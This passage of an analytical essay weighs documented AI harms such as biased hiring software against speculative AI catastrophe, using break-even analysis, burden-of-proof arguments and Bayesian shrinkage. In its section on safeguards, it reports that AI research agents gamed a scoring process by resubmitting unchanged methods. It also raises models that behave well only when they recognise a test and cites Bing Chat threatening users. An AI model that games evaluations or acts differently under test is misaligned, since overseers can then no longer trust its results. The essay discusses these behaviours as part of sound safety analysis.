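Even a remedy that becomes law may have little effect. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to select job applicants and candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may not use such a tool unless they ensure it has been audited for bias and give the required notices. An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary of it. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

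Auditors compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets an American rule of thumb that treats anything lower as a sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

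For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so even if two companies use identical software, only one may have to publish anything. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination.

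Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Many of the audits left out applicants whose sex or race the employer didn't know, which can conceal a low ratio. In the example above, suppose 20 more women had applied without stating their sex and the tool had rejected them all. It would then have advanced 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio would be 0.67, but an audit that left those 20 out would still report 0.8.

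The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The auditors also found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, after the department had reviewed the same companies and found only one.

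A bias-audit law might still work well if it had a clear scope, a public register and a duty to fix what the audits reveal. But a funder who wanted to spend Programme A's money on a law like this one would have almost no basis for estimating how much discrimination it would prevent, even though researchers have documented hiring discrimination for decades.

### Safeguards against an unproven threat

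Evidence about a safeguard can also be good when evidence about the threat is poor. A model's weights are the numbers that result from its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Whether stolen weights would ever lead to a catastrophe is a matter of judgment, but to test whether an intruder could steal them, a developer can pay skilled hackers to try, fix the weaknesses they find, and pay others to try again.

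Suppose stolen weights account for 1 per cent of *p*, and better security would remove a tenth of that share. It would then reduce *p* by one part in a thousand, the same as Programme B. The hackers' success rate before and after the improvements would help the funder estimate the tenth, but she would still have to guess the 1 per cent.

Researchers can test safeguards against misuse in a similar way, and increasingly AI systems can do the testing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. One was compliance with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model help with a harmful request it should refuse. Others included deception, power seeking and flattering agreement with the user. For each behaviour, five agents spent up to two days reading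 the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and comparing results. They tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public tests at once. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

On all ten behaviours, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always to longer simulated conversations. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas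 after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

In another experiment, an agent worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's leading models. It reached 65 per cent on an audit of all ten behaviours, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. (Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was on its fellowship programme.)

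These results count against the idea that nobody can do anything useful about a threat as speculative as AI catastrophe. Deception and power seeking are among the behaviours that people fear most in more capable systems, and here were methods that reduced them. But there are several reasons why the success may not extend to the behaviour that would cause a catastrophe:

- The agents needed tests to improve against. Nobody has a test for a failure that has not yet appeared, or that appears once in ten million conversations. When the agents worked with only one test, their methods did not generalise.
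- Each attempt took half an hour. Some failures may emerge only when a system has worked on its own for days, so researchers would learn about them far more slowly.
- Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.
- The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined cheat might falsify the results.

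Behaviour that people cannot easily judge poses a deeper difficulty. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't. An AI system that behaved well only because it recognised a test would produce the same false confidence.

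These doubts are a good reason not to say that the problem of controlling advanced AI is solved, but Programme B has to remove only a thousandth of *p*. A method with a one-in-ten chance of removing 1 per cent of *p* would be enough. A bigger worry is that the research could raise *p*, if false confidence led a company to release a system that it would otherwise have held back. Remedies for present harms can also backfire, and Wright and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Local Law 144. But that mistake could be detected with better records of who applies and who gets the job, while nobody has a comparable record for *p*.

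### Feedback and accountability

That difference is the best reason to think that well-measured harms are easier to remedy. Measurement may not provide a remedy at the start, but it tells people when a remedy has failed, so they can try another. Imagine that the funder knows of three independent remedies for the harm in Programme A, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, and that a trial of each costs very little. If she can see the results, she can go through them until one works. The chance that at least one does is:

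1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Programme A then saves about 66 lives in expectation instead of 30, and the break-even probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.66 per cent. If the funder couldn't tell whether the first remedy had worked, she would have no reason to switch. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment improved in this way because they got a score for every attempt. With Programme B, the funder might get quick feedback on an intermediate goal such as keeping weights secure, but never on *p* itself.

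Measurement also makes it harder for the people responsible to do nothing. Northpointe published a defence of COMPAS after ProPublica published its counts. New York's department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations after auditors found 17 potential problems where the department had found one. Someone who receives a false debt notice can challenge it in court and demand the money back. By contrast, a company that takes too great a risk of catastrophe has no victim to answer to until the catastrophe happens.

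Still, feedback leads to change only if somebody has both the power and the incentive to act on it. Robodebt ran for four years, although anyone who had reported their income truthfully could tell that the notice was wrong. The government responsible for stopping the scheme was also collecting the money. In New York, Local Law 144 gave the department no power to look for violations, so it depended on complaints from applicants, most of whom didn't know that employers had used software to assess them. Employers had a reason to keep applicants uninformed. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law could cost at most $547,500 a year, whereas publishing an unfavourable audit might invite a much more expensive discrimination suit. City & State (2026) reports a similar weakness in the city's oversight of its own AI, which relies on agencies to disclose the tools they use.

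The incentive to act does not depend on how strong the evidence of harm is. An AI company has commercial reasons to keep rivals from stealing its model weights, however likely it thinks catastrophe is. An employer, by contrast, may prefer not to find out whether its hiring software discriminates.

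## How much evidence is needed before acting

Another defence of premise 3 is that anyone who asks for money or restrictions because of a threat must first show that the threat is real. On this view, campaigners against wrongful arrests have met this burden, and people who fear an AI catastrophe have not. But how much evidence people reasonably demand depends on what happens if they are wrong.

### The costs of the two errors

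Emergency departments and criminal courts both have to decide on incomplete evidence. Hospitals examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack could kill them. Courts let some guilty people go because they consider convicting an innocent person a worse mistake. Price takes this comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas.

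Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis "inductive risk". In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) cites a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner, among others, for the point that planning under uncertainty takes values as well as knowledge. Evidence can help an official estimate how probable a danger is. But how probable it has to be before she acts depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly or to fail to act when necessary, which is partly a question of values. So someone who says that the evidence for AI catastrophe is too weak to act on has also judged how bad each mistake would be, whether or not they state it.

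### The break-even rule

Suppose a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A measure against it costs *C* and would avert a share *s* of the loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, but someone has to pay *C*. The measure is worth its cost when:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*s* × *L*)

In the running example, *C* is the 100 lives that Programme A would have saved and *s* × *L* is 10,000 lives, so the break-even probability is 1 per cent.

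Comparing the two possible errors gives the same threshold. If no catastrophe is coming, choosing Programme B loses the 100 lives that Programme A would have saved. If one is coming, Programme B has one chance in a thousand of preventing it, so choosing Programme A loses 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 lives in expectation. The second error loses 99 times as many lives as the first, so Programme B is the better choice when the odds of a catastrophe are above 1 to 99, a probability of 1 per cent.

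Price's principle is that a worse failure has to be less likely before anyone can safely ignore it. This follows from the formula because a larger *L* lowers the break-even probability. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the break-even probability would be 0.1 per cent, the bottom of the funder's range, so Programme B would be at least as good as Programme A throughout the range. If it would kill only 1 million, the break-even probability would be 10 per cent and Programme A would always be better.

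Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", leaves out what a measure costs and how much it achieves. His rough ceiling on acceptable risk, taken from aviation, is one in 10 million. At that probability, Programme B would save a thousandth of a life in expectation. So a risk can exceed his ceiling and still be a poor reason to fund Programme B.

But Price mainly addresses whether to take a threat seriously at all. He was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already poses risks. Listening to a warning or commissioning a study takes little effort, so even a small probability of catastrophe can justify it. Restricting an industry imposes a much larger burden and needs a higher probability.

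### Break-even analysis in practice

American regulators use the same reasoning when they cannot put a figure on a rule's benefits. They ask how large the benefits would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. The legal scholar Sunstein (2014) explains this method in *The Limits of Quantification*. He often dealt with it when he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

One of his cases is the US Department of Transportation's 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The department expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, but could quantify only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. It went ahead because of benefits it had not quantified, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child and making parking easier.

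Sunstein remarks that the department did no formal break-even analysis, but its figures are enough for a simple one. For total benefits to match costs, the unpriced benefits had to be worth at least $150 million if costs were at the low end of their range and the priced benefits at the high end, and at least $355 million if the reverse was true. American agencies at the time valued preventing one death at about $9 million, so the unpriced benefits had to be worth as much as preventing between 17 and 39 deaths. An official who has no idea what a parent's anguish is worth in dollars may still be able to judge whether they were.

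According to Sunstein, breakeven analysis is most useful when officials can set a lower or upper bound on a rule's benefits. If a rule costs $200 million and its benefits are worth at least that much, officials can adopt it without knowing how much more the benefits are worth.

The funder in the running example also has bounds, 0.1 and 5 per cent, but they are on opposite sides of the break-even point, so she cannot use the break-even rule to choose between the programmes. If the range were 2 to 5 per cent, she could choose Programme B without knowing *p* exactly, and if it were 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, she could choose Programme A. Where officials have no helpful bounds, Sunstein recommends that they specify what information is missing and the conditions under which the measure would be justified. The funder can at least specify that Programme B is justified if *p* is above 1 per cent.

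Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts that officials can set reliable bounds on rare disasters. Agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists might use passenger jets as weapons and that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Farber also warns against asking only whether a harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose the funder thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that *p* is 0.1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. Then *p* is probably far below the break-even point, but with 10 expected lives saved at the lower value and 500 at the higher, Programme B still does better than Programme A:

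0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 500 = 108

This calculation only helps people who can say how likely each value of *p* is. For those who can't, Farber suggests consulting a broader pool of experts, but experts disagree about AI catastrophe.

### The argument from legitimacy

The calculation so far gives a harm the same weight regardless of who suffers it or who causes it. Criminal courts, by contrast, place the burden of proof on the prosecution even when the defendant may be dangerous, partly because a wrongful conviction misuses the state's power over a particular person.

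In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI. People who give odds on a horse race don't owe anyone an explanation, but a government that restricts people because of a probability does. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
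2. Restricting AI development would limit freedom, and the costs would fall more heavily on some people than on others, such as those who benefit from openly released models.
3. Advocates justify such restrictions by a high probability of catastrophe.
4. Nobody can explain that probability to a reasonable sceptic, since there are no comparable cases and no reliable theory to derive it from.
5. Therefore the state should not impose the restrictions on this ground.

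Step 3 is open to challenge. If the loss would be large enough, an official only has to claim that there is good reason to think the probability is above a low threshold, not that it is high. It isn't enough that nobody has ruled the threat out. Nobody has ruled out an alien invasion either, and as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, governments don't worry much about that. But her reason could come from past events instead of a forecast. Anyone can examine the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, which happened after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, although the attacks are limited evidence about a catastrophe.

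The conclusion also covers fewer measures than it may appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts of extinction, so a private foundation could choose Programme B without violating their principle. Taxpayers have to fund a public agency, but they pay the same amount whichever programme it chooses, so the agency owes them an explanation for Programme A as well. Requirements to test AI systems or disclose information do compel companies, though far less severely than a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor think policies with lower stakes need less justification, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

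The argument from legitimacy therefore supports premise 3 well for severe restrictions, but only weakly for decisions about dividing a budget.

Declining to regulate may need a justification too. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), which proposes reforms to how American agencies deal with extreme risks, argues that doing nothing is one of a policymaker's options and that choosing it is an implicit bet on the outcome. If AI can cause a catastrophe, a government that leaves developers alone exposes everyone to the danger, including people who never agreed to it. Those people could also ask for a reason, and "the probability is unknown" would satisfy them no better than it would satisfy a company facing a ban.

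The view that a state is more responsible for what it forbids than for what it allows is plausible when people's choices mainly affect themselves, as with mountaineering, but less so when they endanger others. Governments don't usually wait for an explosion before they regulate the storage of explosives near houses. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related objection, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. A telephone line for reporting AI incidents might be worth having even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible, but it would be an inadequate response to a risk of 5 per cent.

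### Who benefits from a demand for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to requiring a high standard of evidence before governments commit to regulating AI. They are responding to a varied group of politicians and researchers who want firm evidence first. One is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill and wrote that policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

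Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers can easily detect when a language model insults a group of people, but they have more trouble detecting the subtler prejudices that often remain after developers train the insults away. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. And past experience may give little warning of an unprecedented disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

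The last of these problems is specific to catastrophes, but the others also make present harms harder to prove. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, as saying there "hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Since few job applicants know when software has assessed them, evidence would be scarce even if discrimination were common. Anyone who sets a high standard of evidence for catastrophe should expect opponents of regulation to apply it to present harms too.

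In 1965 a cancer doctor testified to the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

Casper and colleagues use tobacco and climate change to show how industries have delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. The examples support that point, but they don't show how often such demands are mistaken, because the warnings turned out to be right in both cases. A fair test would also count false alarms. Tobacco is a poor parallel to AI catastrophe in another way. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so Congress already had strong evidence that smoking was killing people. Climate change is a closer parallel, since scientists predicted much of the damage before anyone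 could observe it.

### Regulation that produces evidence

Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a ban, but they see it as a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules would improve that understanding.

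Casper and colleagues list 15 such goals. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, pay for independent risk assessments and report serious incidents. The law would also protect employees who reveal violations. Casper and colleagues think these duties must be compulsory because companies have a reason not to keep records of danger. They quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opponent in court.

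The break-even rule supports cheap measures of this kind. Suppose a reporting requirement cost as much as saving one life and reduced *p* by one part in 10,000, a tenth of Programme B's effect. It would save 1,000 × *p* lives in expectation, so its break-even probability would be 0.1 per cent, the bottom of the funder's range. She therefore wouldn't need to know where in the range *p* lay. These figures are invented, and they leave out the value of the new evidence for later decisions. They also don't show whether that evidence would arrive in time, a problem that some writers on AI policy call the "evidence dilemma".

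Narayanan and Kapoor could accept many of these rules, because the records would be useful even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible. Developers' reports on how people use their systems could supply some of the usage figures needed to calculate how often harm occurs, which incident databases lack. Companies may worry that the records will lead to lawsuits or stricter laws. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that a democratic society should not be protected from information about the products it uses.

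Casper and colleagues are probably too optimistic about how much evidence process regulation would produce. New York's bias audit law is largely regulation of this kind, yet it left researchers unable to tell whether discrimination had fallen. Casper and colleagues would give authorities access to unredacted documents and let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. These powers might prevent a similar failure, but only if each law made clear which companies it covered and gave somebody the means to check.

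### Reasons as well as numbers

Agencies that have to weigh costs against benefits could assess catastrophic risks without relying on a single disputed probability. Phillips-Robins wants them to avoid two mistakes: taking a dangerous step without considering the small chance of disaster, and rejecting all safeguards because nobody can justify them as definitely as seat belts.

He would still use the numbers but not rely on them alone, because they can depend heavily on assumptions about extreme outcomes. His example is an estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide has a 5 per cent chance of warming the planet by more than five degrees. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, warming of more than about six degrees is very unlikely. If they follow a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extremes are more common, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 per cent. Both distributions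 fit the original estimate, but they imply very different expected damage.

Phillips-Robins therefore proposes that an agency whose calculation depends on a very small probability of a very large loss should also make a plausible case in words. For Programme B, the agency could describe how a catastrophe might happen, which step the programme would prevent and the evidence that it would work. Agencies would also report regularly on the extreme risks in their field, including experts' estimates and how uncertain those estimates are, and would have to justify inaction as well as action.

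This would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, because citizens could examine and dispute the reasons. A reasonable person could still reject the probability, so such a case might justify a research grant or a reporting requirement but not a ban on building new systems.

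## Whether poorly supported estimates should be discounted

Another defence of premise 3 is that people should mark down a poorly supported estimate before acting on it. This argument can appeal even to someone who ranks programmes purely by expected value, since she wants those values to be accurate.

### Bayesian shrinkage

Suppose a new restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that charity evaluator, used this example against donors who rank charities by rough calculations alone. He admired the solution of a beer-rating website, which in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews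 then scored:

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 ≈ 3.97

A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored about 4.70.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It combines an estimate with a prior, which is what someone would expect before seeing the estimate. Karnofsky proposed doing the same for charities, using a formula that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote up for GiveWell. It assumes that the true values of programmes and the errors in the estimates both follow normal distributions (bell curves). If programmes save *m* lives on average, with standard deviation *t*, and an estimate *V* has standard error *s*, then:

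adjusted estimate = *m* + *w* × (*V* − *m*), where *w* = *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²)

The weight *w* is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very rough one.

Suppose programmes of the kind the funder considers save 50 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 50. An analyst estimates that Programme A will save 100 lives and Programme B will save 255. The estimate for B is the average if *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent.

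| | Estimate | Standard error | Weight | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 100 | 10 | 0.96 | 98 |
| Programme B | 255 | 250 | 0.04 | 58 |

The ranking reverses. With a standard error of 250, Programme B would need an estimate of 1,300 lives saved to match Programme A, which would require a *p* of 13 per cent. Research that cut the standard error to about 90 would also make the two programmes equal, with the estimate still at 255.

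Shrinkage can also count against documented harms, however, because many of them are poorly measured. If the standard error for Programme A were 100, its adjusted estimate would be only 60. Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. If the analyst had put *p* at 0.1 per cent and estimated that Programme B saves 10 lives, with its standard error unchanged, the formula would raise the figure to 48. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in a comment on Karnofsky's post, where he said he would adjust a below-average estimate upwards. A sceptic's low guess therefore also needs correcting if it is poorly supported.

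Ord also remarked that Karnofsky was really criticising a careless way of calculating expected values, and that people should still maximise them once they have calculated them correctly. If the funder had already allowed for the weakness of the forecasts when she gave even odds to 0.1 and 5 per cent, then 255 would be her adjusted estimate, and shrinking it again would count the same weakness twice.

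### The optimizer's curse

The case for shrinkage is stronger when someone chooses the option with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest one is more likely to be too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Its simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all truly worth zero. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

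This effect is large on the funder's scale. Suppose she looked at three speculative programmes that each really saved 50 lives, and her estimates had a standard error of 250. The highest estimate would average 50 + 0.85 × 250, or about 262 lives, so Programme B's estimate of 255 is unremarkable if it was the highest of three. With ten such programmes, the highest estimate would average about 435.

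*The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, describes a simulation comparing 15 well-evidenced interventions with 15 speculative ones. Both groups had the same spread of true effects, but the errors in the speculative group's estimates were four times as large. Choosing the highest raw estimate meant choosing a speculative intervention 93 per cent of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest raw estimate. Shrinking all the estimates did better still, because a speculative intervention could still be chosen if its estimate was high enough.

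The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share the same errors, and Smith and Winkler found that it also weakens as the options' true values move further apart. But it still provides a sound statistical reason to favor options with firmer evidence, at least where the true effects of the speculative options vary no more than those of the others. Karnofsky also argued, on practical grounds, that donors who take rough estimates at face value reward charities for making bold claims and disclosing few details that might contradict them.

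### How much depends on the prior

titotal stresses that the right discount depends on how much the errors vary relative to the true effects. If the true effects of speculative programmes are also four times as varied, those programmes deserve no extra discount.

In the running example, Programme A ranks above Programme B mainly because the prior's standard deviation is 50. With the same average, Programme B's adjusted estimate would exceed Programme A's once the standard deviation passed about 142. At 250, Programme B's would be more than 150 lives and Programme A's about 100.

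The narrower prior also implies that a *p* of 5 per cent is almost impossible, before anyone has looked at evidence about AI. If *p* is 5 per cent, Programme B saves 500 lives, which is nine standard deviations above the average of 50. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value that high is less than one in a billion billion. A prior based on the results of ordinary health charities cannot justify such confidence, because those results contain no information about whether people will lose control of AI systems.

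Karnofsky recognised that no group of programmes is the obvious source for a prior. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with everything people do for others. He preferred to rely on an openly stated intuition. But a discount based on intuition is another judgment that a sceptic can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts of extinction for lacking comparable past events. That lack is just as much of a problem for anyone deciding how far to discount the forecasts.

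Experience with ordinary charities is more relevant to the claim that Programme B would remove a thousandth of *p*. Karnofsky reports that the more GiveWell examined cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism it found. This is a reason to doubt claims about what any programme will achieve, including one against a threat that is certainly real.

The adjusted estimate depends on the shape of the prior as well as its width. Suppose nine programmes in ten follow the original prior, while one in ten comes from a group with the same average but a standard deviation of 500, which includes some very large successes and some disasters. The table shows how this fatter-tailed prior changes the adjusted estimate for Programme B if the standard error stays at 250.

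| Analyst's estimate for B | Adjusted, normal prior | Adjusted, fatter-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 58 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 756 |
| 2,000 | 125 | 1,610 |

An estimate of 255 still most likely comes from an ordinary programme and a large error, so the fatter tail makes little difference to the result. An estimate of 1,000 would be very hard to explain that way, so the formula implies that the programme is probably exceptional. Under the original prior, by contrast, even an estimate of 2,000 would be almost entirely error.

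### When ignorance raises the expected loss

So far, not knowing much has moved the estimate for Programme B towards an ordinary value, but it can also raise the estimate. Suppose the funder doesn't know how many people a catastrophe would kill, and thinks that 1 million, 10 million and 100 million are equally likely. The average is 37 million, well above the middle figure of 10 million, because a toll ten times higher adds 90 million deaths while one ten times lower removes only 9 million. Programme B therefore saves 37,000 × *p* lives in expectation, and the break-even probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.27 per cent.

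The economist Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took this much further with what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns consumption, meaning what people have to live on, after any damage from climate change. In outline:

1. Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption. People know the general shape of its probability distribution but must infer its spread from a limited number of observations.
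2. Because they cannot rule out a very large spread, extreme outcomes become more likely than under a normal distribution. As *y* falls towards disaster, its probability shrinks only like 1/|*y*|*ᵏ*, where *k* is larger the more people know.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a standard economic model its value is proportional to e^(−*ay*), where *a* measures aversion to risk, so it grows exponentially as *y* falls.
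4. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is the sum of these values multiplied by their probabilities. Exponential growth eventually outruns any fixed power of *y*, so the sum is infinite.

More observations increase *k*, but no finite number of them makes the sum finite. Weitzman concluded that, other things being equal, the more speculative the tiny probabilities of extreme events are, "the less ignorable" they become. He named "runaway computer systems" among the other threats the theorem might apply to, though he found climate change more worrying.

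Because nobody can spend an infinite amount, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption to represent the end of civilisation. This makes the answer finite but very sensitive to how much society would give up to avoid that end. In one of his examples, people would sacrifice about 83 per cent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ended life.

The main objection is that the theorem depends on an implausible view of how bad things can get. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that welfare in Weitzman's model falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were one in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also objects that the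 theorem leaves out policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their destructiveness would not affect which policy to choose.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed these and other criticisms. He found that an extended version of the theorem could cover choices between policies, provided that a policy changes the probabilities of the worst outcomes without eliminating them. The objection about welfare still held, because under a different but also reasonable measure of welfare, the expected loss is finite even when extreme outcomes are relatively likely. Economists would still have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be for society, a question Millner thinks they have neglected.

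The infinite result does not apply to the running example, which counts deaths, because a catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive. The more modest effect does apply, so uncertainty about the death toll can make Programme B more valuable. Error in the analyst's estimate, however, makes it less valuable. Saying only that the evidence is weak therefore does not yet give the funder a reason to raise or lower her figure.

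### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Like Richards and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor compare concern about AI catastrophe with Pascal's wager. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they apply the comparison to people who count every human life, physical or simulated, that extinction would prevent. Counting this way would always make preventing extinction everyone's top priority. The case for Programme B is different because it depends on a finite number of deaths. It fails whenever *p* is below 1 per cent, whereas the wager has no break-even probability because its stake is infinite.

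The problem known as Pascal's mugging arises even when the stake is finite, as long as it is very large. A stranger demands ten dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh any doubt. Even if the chance that he is lying is 99.99 per cent, he can offset it by multiplying the number of victims by ten thousand.

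Karnofsky thinks shrinkage solves the problem of the mugger. Suppose the value of a person's actions is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's claim has a value of *X* with a standard error that is also *X*. The adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so the more extravagant threat counts for less. Ord replied that a normal prior is wrong for this case. With a fatter-tailed prior, the adjusted value might not fall in this way, so the mugger may still succeed.

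The usual estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, one in a thousand or one in twenty, are far higher than the probability that a stranger has magic powers. The probability that a single programme would prevent the catastrophe is much smaller. Even if *p* is 5 per cent, Programme B has only a one in 20,000 chance of doing so.

But small changes in probability are routine in safety work. If about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident, an extra inspection cannot reduce the risk on any one flight by more than one in 10 million. An airline operates enough flights to expect a benefit eventually, while the catastrophe will happen once or not at all. Still, Programme B could be one of many. If 500 funders each paid for a different programme that removed a thousandth of the original risk, and the effects added up, they would halve *p*. At a *p* of 5 per cent, they would together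 have one chance in 40 of preventing the catastrophe.

### Discounting weak evidence and ignoring small probabilities

Some people would avoid the mugger by ignoring every probability below a threshold, such as one in 10,000. This is not the same as discounting a weak estimate. Shrinkage corrects what the funder believes, and better evidence can reverse the correction. A threshold changes how she decides, and it applies however good the evidence is. (A preference for known probabilities over unknown ones also leaves her beliefs as they are.)

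The two rules can give opposite results. Weitzman mentions an asteroid impact of a size that occurs about once in 100 million years, which has roughly one chance in 500,000 of occurring in the next two centuries. Astronomers have good evidence for such frequencies, so shrinkage would barely change the figure, but the threshold would reduce it to zero. An unexplained forecast of a 5 per cent chance of AI catastrophe would easily pass the threshold, but shrinkage might greatly reduce it.

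If the threshold were applied to what a single programme achieves, it would make Programme B worthless throughout the funder's range, even if everyone knew that *p* was exactly 5 per cent. Firmer evidence would make no difference, so the threshold does not support the argument from firmer evidence. It would also lead each of the 500 funders to reject a programme that they would take seriously if they considered all 500 together.

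## Ambiguity aversion and which risk it favours

A funder may accept that Programme B would save 255 lives on average and still prefer Programme A, because she dislikes staking money on an unknown probability. This ambiguity aversion would give her more reason to fund the problem with firmer evidence, even after she had made every statistical adjustment she should.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg made the preference famous in 1961 with thought experiments about drawing balls from urns. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a version with 120 balls in an urn. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player wins $10 if she bets correctly on the colour of one ball. She chooses first between betting on black and betting on red, and then between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on "red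 or yellow".

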